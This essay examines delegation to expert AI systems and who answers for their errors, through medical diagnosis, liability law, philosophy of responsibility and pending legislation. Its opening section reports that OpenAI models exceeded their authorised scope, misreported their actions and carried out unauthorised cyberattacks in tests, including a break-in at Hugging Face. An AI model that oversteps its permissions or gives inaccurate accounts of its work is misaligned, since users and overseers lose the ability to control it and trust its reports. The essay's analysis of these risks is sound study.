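Delegation can also fail when a machine is very good at its task, because the machine may do things nobody authorised. The user of an AI agent may look only at the result. OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release in October 2026, to take on more complex tasks with less human help.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond its assigned task without checking with the user and had not always accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according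 to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

Yet Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult work and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described the balance as difficult, because OpenAI wants an agent to push through obstacles without exceeding its permissions. A system rewarded in training for finishing tasks can mistake a limit on its permissions for an obstacle.

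Tests of skill can miss this problem. Suppose one agent completes 90 tasks out of 100 but exceeds its instructions in 10 of them, while another completes 80 and exceeds its instructions once. The first agent does better on Millar and Kerr's test, which counts good results. A hospital that wanted an agent to chase unpaid bills might sensibly choose the second, since one unauthorised search through patients' records could do it more harm than ten unpaid bills. People expect the same restraint of human experts. A surgeon wrongs a patient by operating without consent, however skilfully she does it.

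The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, the model on which the shelved version was based. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated cybersecurity exercises, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, and sometimes continued after being told explicitly what was out of bounds. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, so the figures don't predict how often it would do such things for ordinary customers. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

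OpenAI's decision is another exception to the forecast, because the company held back a model more capable than its predecessor. The inaccurate reports may be the more serious fault for anyone who delegates work and reviews it afterwards. An employer who learns that an agent has overstepped can undo some of the damage and narrow its permissions. But if she has only the agent's own account of its work, she may never learn that it overstepped, so she needs a separate record of what it did.

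## Who answers when an expert machine is wrong

When an agent exceeds its permissions, something has plainly gone wrong, and whoever deployed it can look for the fault. But a diagnostic system can recommend the wrong drug even when it works exactly as its makers intended.

Suppose the physician with the feverish patient sets aside her own suspicion and follows the system. Two days later the laboratory identifies the organism she had suspected, and by then the patient has died. The family asks the hospital for an explanation.

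### A reason for the policy but not for the decision

The hospital can explain why it relied on the system, which had been right in nine such cases out of ten, but not why the system picked this organism for this patient. Millar and Kerr noticed this paradox, and they argue that product liability and negligence, the two usual routes to compensation, are both poorly suited to such cases.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products do. Millar and Kerr think it suits machines that are mere tools. A car-painting robot that swings its arm into a worker has malfunctioned, but the diagnostic system can misdiagnose a patient without malfunctioning, since anyone who buys a system with a 90% success rate expects it to be wrong about one patient in ten.

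This is not quite right, because American courts also recognise defects in a product's design and in its warnings. In an earlier example, a system was right about only half of the patients on drugs that suppress the immune system. If the developer knew of such a weakness and didn't tell hospitals, a family could sue over the missing warning without knowing how the system had reached its conclusion. Product liability fails when nobody can trace an error to something the developer should have done differently, which may be the case for most errors made by an opaque system.

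Negligence concerns conduct, and courts judge a human doctor's conduct with the help of testimony from other doctors. Millar and Kerr see two obstacles to judging a machine the same way. Nobody has settled what a "reasonable robot" would have done, and perhaps nobody, including the programmers, can explain the machine's decision on the hospital's behalf.

A court might try to fill the first gap by comparing the system with its rivals, but it couldn't just ask whether a rival would have got this patient right. Suppose three systems are each right about 95% of patients and make independent errors. When one of them is wrong, the chance that at least one of the other two is right is

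1 − 0.05² = 99.75%.

Almost every error would then count as negligent, even though the three systems are equally good. A fairer standard would compare their records on similar patients. The comparison could show that the hospital had bought a poor system, but not that the reasoning about this patient was faulty.

The second obstacle mostly hurts the family. The hospital has a decent defence because it relied on the decision-maker with the better record, but the family would need the machine's reasoning to show that it was flawed. On Millar and Kerr's figures, if every error harms someone, the physician alone would harm 30 of 100 patients and the machine 10. If 6 of the physician's errors were provably careless, those 6 patients would receive compensation and 24 would get nothing. Perhaps none of the machine's 10 victims could prove fault. Patients are still better off with the machine, because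 fewer are harmed and fewer go uncompensated. But if the machine's victims can't prove fault, the hospital won't face the kind of lawsuits that would give it a reason to deal with careless physicians.

Millar and Kerr think that requiring machines to be able to explain themselves could help keep humans in control but might also limit the good these machines could do. They don't conclude that lawyers should insist on this requirement, and they leave open which model of liability should replace the present ones.

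### Whether the physician is responsible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts hold that a person is morally responsible for a harm only if she helped to cause it, could have foreseen it and acted freely. The physician gave the drug on the basis of a verdict she had no way to check. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven has argued that people in her position are not morally responsible for the accidents that follow. Rooksby (2009) sets out and criticises van den Hoven's argument in *How to be a responsible slave*.

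Van den Hoven starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's term *epistemic dependence*, which means having good reason to believe an expert's claim without being able to assess it oneself. Some people who depend on a computer in this way also work in what van den Hoven calls an *epistemic niche*. They can't follow what the computer is doing, testing can't rule out errors in it, and they have to decide quickly without outside help. They therefore can't question the system as people would normally question an expert, and van den Hoven describes them as *epistemically enslaved*.

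He then argues that an enslaved user doesn't know the grounds for what she believes, so she can neither decide for herself what to do nor fully justify her actions to others. Since both abilities are part of moral autonomy, he concludes that she isn't responsible for a disaster caused by the system's error.

Rooksby's first objection is that this condition is very common. People depend in much the same way on their mechanics and on the designers of the buildings they work in, and they often have to act fast. If enslavement removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we usually think.

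Her second objection is more important. Van den Hoven thinks that users in a niche have no choice but to believe the system. Rooksby replies with the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something and accepting it. Suppose an air traffic controller sees a plane heading for a runway that her computer reports as clear. She may still believe her eyes but accept the computer's report, that is, act on it, because the computer is usually more reliable than she is. If there is a crash, her defence is that it was rational to defer, not that the computer left her no choice.

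Even a user who can't doubt the information may have a choice about what to do with it. Van den Hoven mentions French police officers who shot and killed a driver because a computer had wrongly listed his car as stolen. Rooksby points out that the listing included no instructions on how to respond. Ignorance excuses people only for what they couldn't have avoided while ignorant, and the officers could have stopped the car more safely even while believing it was stolen.

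Both points apply to the physician. She still suspected the other organism, so the system did not control her beliefs. Accepting its verdict was reasonable if machines like it are right in 27 out of 34 disagreements, as in the earlier calculation. But she also chose a drug. In MYCIN's sample consultation, a single drug covered all four candidate organisms. If a safe drug would have covered both disputed organisms, her doubts were a reason to use it, and she ought to explain why she didn't.

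In 1988, an American warship, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian. They didn't challenge the *Vincennes* because their captains thought its sophisticated Aegis defence system had given its crew information they lacked. The captains had their own evidence that the plane was civilian. On Rooksby's view, they would have to show that it was reasonable to assume Aegis had better information.

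### Responsibilities before the emergency

Van den Hoven doesn't excuse users completely. He holds that anyone with a task also has a *meta-task responsibility*, a duty to make sure that conditions allow her to do it without causing harm. So the physician might have to answer for working with a system she couldn't check, even if she was blameless that night.

Rooksby thinks this asks too much of one employee. A man who is solely responsible for feeding his dog can plan for what might go wrong, for example by keeping his Saturdays free and checking whether the butcher will have meat. A physician can keep up her own skills, but she can't find faults in software that even its designers can't guarantee. If she hired a specialist to look for them, she couldn't judge the specialist's work either. She may not know whether a wrong figure came from the software or from the person who entered it, possibly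 her own superior.

Rooksby thinks the duty to check falls first on the organisation, which should divide it fairly and in the way that works best. She suggests giving staff extra time and training, and ways to report problems, such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints service.

This gives the responsibility to those who can meet it. The physician had only a few minutes to find out which patients the system handles badly, but the hospital may have had years. Rooksby concedes that sharing the duty in this way may leave no obvious person to hold responsible after a disaster. A hospital can reduce that danger by naming the person who must monitor the system and giving her the power to suspend it.

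### Computers presented as decision-makers

In *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), the psychologists Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argue that computers can't be responsible for anything, because responsibility requires intentions and computers have none. But they think designers can obscure this. Some systems leave users with such mechanical work that the users lose the sense of acting for themselves. Others present the computer as if it were an agent, for example by giving it a human personality or letting it make decisions.

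One of Friedman and Kahn's examples is APACHE, a program that predicts whether patients in intensive care will survive. They object to connecting such a program directly to life support so that it could end treatment by itself. They also fear that using it only for advice could have much the same effect, because staff might get so used to following its recommendations that a physician who disagreed would seem to be challenging the whole medical community.

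The experiments on users support part of this, since expressions of doubt made people defer less. A developer who removes them to make a product more impressive therefore shares the blame for the wrong answers people then accept. But a hospital can delegate a decision without hiding human responsibility, which is the fault Friedman and Kahn identify. The British liver score determines which patient comes first, and everybody involved knows that people wrote the formula and can change it.

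### Responsibility gaps as human choices

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, because nobody has enough control over what they do to take responsibility for it. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that using them would be unethical.

Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies that if such a gap appears, people will have chosen it. She argues that a society can decide to use a machine that nobody can understand or control without also accepting that nobody will answer for what it does. She also denies that technology must become ever more independent, since funders, regulators and the public all influence what engineers build.

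Johnson uses "responsibility" mainly to mean accountability, which she defines, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. A forum might be a court, a profession or the public. Its expectations come from laws, codes of conduct and custom, so people can change them when a new technology arrives.

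Strict liability already avoids the problem of control, because it makes a company pay for certain harms whether or not it was at fault. Suppose a diagnostic system's errors seriously harm one patient in 1,000, and the average award is $200,000. A developer that had to compensate every harmed patient would need to charge an extra $200 per patient. Halving the errors would save the developer $100 per patient, so it would have a reason to build a better version if doing so cost less than that. Families would not have to prove carelessness, and judges would not need to understand the software.

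Strict liability would therefore restore much of the incentive that negligence law loses. Such arrangements are possible, since the maker of LumineticsCore has accepted liability by contract. Strict liability wouldn't give the family the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability includes, but the developer could at least explain how it had tested the system, why it sold it for patients like this one and what it had changed since the death. Danaher would welcome some responsibility gaps for tragic choices, but a blood infection has a correct diagnosis, so his argument doesn't excuse anyone here.

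Paying compensation shouldn't end the inquiry, because several people may have contributed to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of earlier accidents, and they found it hard to blame any single person. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies computing, warns that once someone has paid, others may feel they are no longer responsible. She wants everyone who contributed to answer for their part. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, describes the opposite danger, that the person nearest the system takes the blame despite barely controlling it. She calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of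 a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The four accounts lead to different conclusions about the death of the feverish patient:

| Account | Physician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Hoven | Not responsible for acting on the error, but may have to answer for not securing safe conditions beforehand | Each manager has the same duty for her own tasks | Each programmer has the same duty for his own tasks |
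| Rooksby | Must show that it was reasonable to accept the verdict and to choose that drug | Has the first duty to organise checks, training and reporting | May or may not be at fault, depending on the circumstances |
| Friedman and Kahn | Remains a moral agent, however the system presents itself | At fault if it let advice turn into orders | At fault if the design made the computer seem responsible |
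| Johnson | Answers for her own contribution | Answers for adopting and using the system | Answers for the design, even if it couldn't control the verdict |

Rooksby and Johnson together give the most plausible account of this death. The physician should explain her choice of drug, and the hospital should explain why it used the system for such patients. The developer should pay if the law or a contract makes it liable even when it is not at fault. Perhaps none of them can say why the system chose the wrong organism, but each made a decision that they can explain.

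### When the law requires the machine

So far, the physician has risked liability by following the machine. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by the legal scholar Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau, considers what happens when she begins to risk liability by not following the machine.

They argue that once machines are demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis, existing American malpractice law will make using them part of the standard of care. A doctor can already be negligent for ignoring a proven test, and the same would apply to ignoring a superior diagnostic system. At first, a doctor and a machine together may do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. As the machines improve, the doctor's corrections will help less, and hospitals will come under legal and ethical pressure to leave diagnosis to the machine.

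The earlier example shows how strong this pressure could be. Over 1,000 patients, the physician with a good sense of when to intervene would correct 42 of the machine's wrong diagnoses and replace 27 of its correct ones with wrong ones. The 42 patients she helped would have no reason to sue, but the other 27 could all complain that she had overruled a system with a better record than hers. A hospital that had to pay damages to those 27 might forbid her to intervene, even though her interventions would produce 15 more correct diagnoses overall.

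Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worry that patients would eventually suffer if machines made most diagnoses. The records used to train later machines would consist largely of those diagnoses, and doctors might no longer be able to audit them. If a system regularly mistakes a rare infection for a common one and nobody checks, the records will list those patients under the common infection, and a new version trained on those records will repeat the mistake. A test against the same records would count the wrong diagnoses as correct.

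Their remedy is to change the standard of care to require physicians to take a meaningful part in diagnosis. This would protect a hospital that kept its doctors involved and preserve a source of judgement independent of the machine.

However, this remedy might give patients worse diagnoses now to protect the quality of later ones. When researchers pooled 106 experiments, they found that adding a human tended to make results worse if the machine was the better of the two. A hospital could limit this harm by having physicians diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the machine's verdict, then comparing both diagnoses with later laboratory results. That would preserve some of the physicians' skill and provide independent evidence without giving every physician a veto. A rule that only required a doctor's signature would do neither, and would make the doctor a "moral crumple zone",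 someone who takes the blame for errors they had little control over.

Much of this is a forecast about courts, which may move more slowly than Froomkin and his colleagues expect. But it is another reason to think people will delegate more, because a hospital might hand decisions to a machine to avoid being sued, whatever its doctors think of the machine.

### What lawmakers give the machine

No single law makes a machine an expert. Lawmakers have instead considered separate parts of a human expert's position, such as the right to give evidence or to prescribe:

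| Measure | Status | What the machine would get | What stays with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Draft under study | A route into court under the standard for expert testimony | Cross-examination and, ordinarily, explaining the system's reliability |
| Healthy Technology Act, a US federal bill | Introduced in January 2025 | The power to prescribe | Authorising the system; the bill doesn't settle who pays for harm |
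| California's Assembly Bill 489 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing | Professional titles and any suggestion of a health-care licence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Nothing | The duty to supervise and the power to overrule |

American courts already test human experts under Rule 702, which requires their testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by offering a machine's output without an expert. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* mentions a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis. The dead patient's family might obtain such a report from a second system and have it presented by a technician who had only run the system. Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to the report.

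*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) presents a revised version of the rule from the committee that drafted it. Under this version, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude that result. But an expert could overcome the presumption of exclusion by describing the system's training and citing evidence such as validation studies that show a low error rate.

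A track record could therefore substitute for an explanation, much as Millar and Kerr suggest, but the committee wants more than good average performance. In its note, it tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. These questions would help identify the system that does well overall but badly with patients on certain drugs. The committee also recognises that nobody can cross-examine a machine, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that its output is reliable.

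The rule may never take effect. National Law Review reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Some critics feared the rule would cover ordinary evidence such as location data, and others feared that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts it would require. Furman reports that in May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to recommend action yet. It held expert panels on 15 October, where speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

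The Healthy Technology Act goes much further than Utah's pilot, which covers only renewals. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, provided that a state authorised the system and the Food and Drug Administration approved or cleared it. A 2023 version of the bill lapsed, and this one will too unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose her licence and her living. If a regulator withdrew an AI system's authorisation, the only loss would fall on the company behind it, so a law of this kind ought to state what the company owes patients.

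California's law bars developers and companies that deploy AI from using titles or phrases, in advertising or in the product itself, that imply a licensed human is providing the care. Licensing boards can enforce this. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from giving medical advice, or from sounding like a doctor without claiming to be one. But people trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had given them, so the law removes one cue that can increase deference without improving the advice.

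The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers systems that triage emergency patients, and the later one covers AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

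The Act would thus require that a physician in a European emergency department have the power to overrule the machine. But if courts there came to treat the machine's output as the standard of care, she would risk a lawsuit each time she used that power. A hospital's list of the patients its system handles badly would then help her decide when to overrule it, and would give her evidence beyond her own confidence to cite if she turned out to be wrong.
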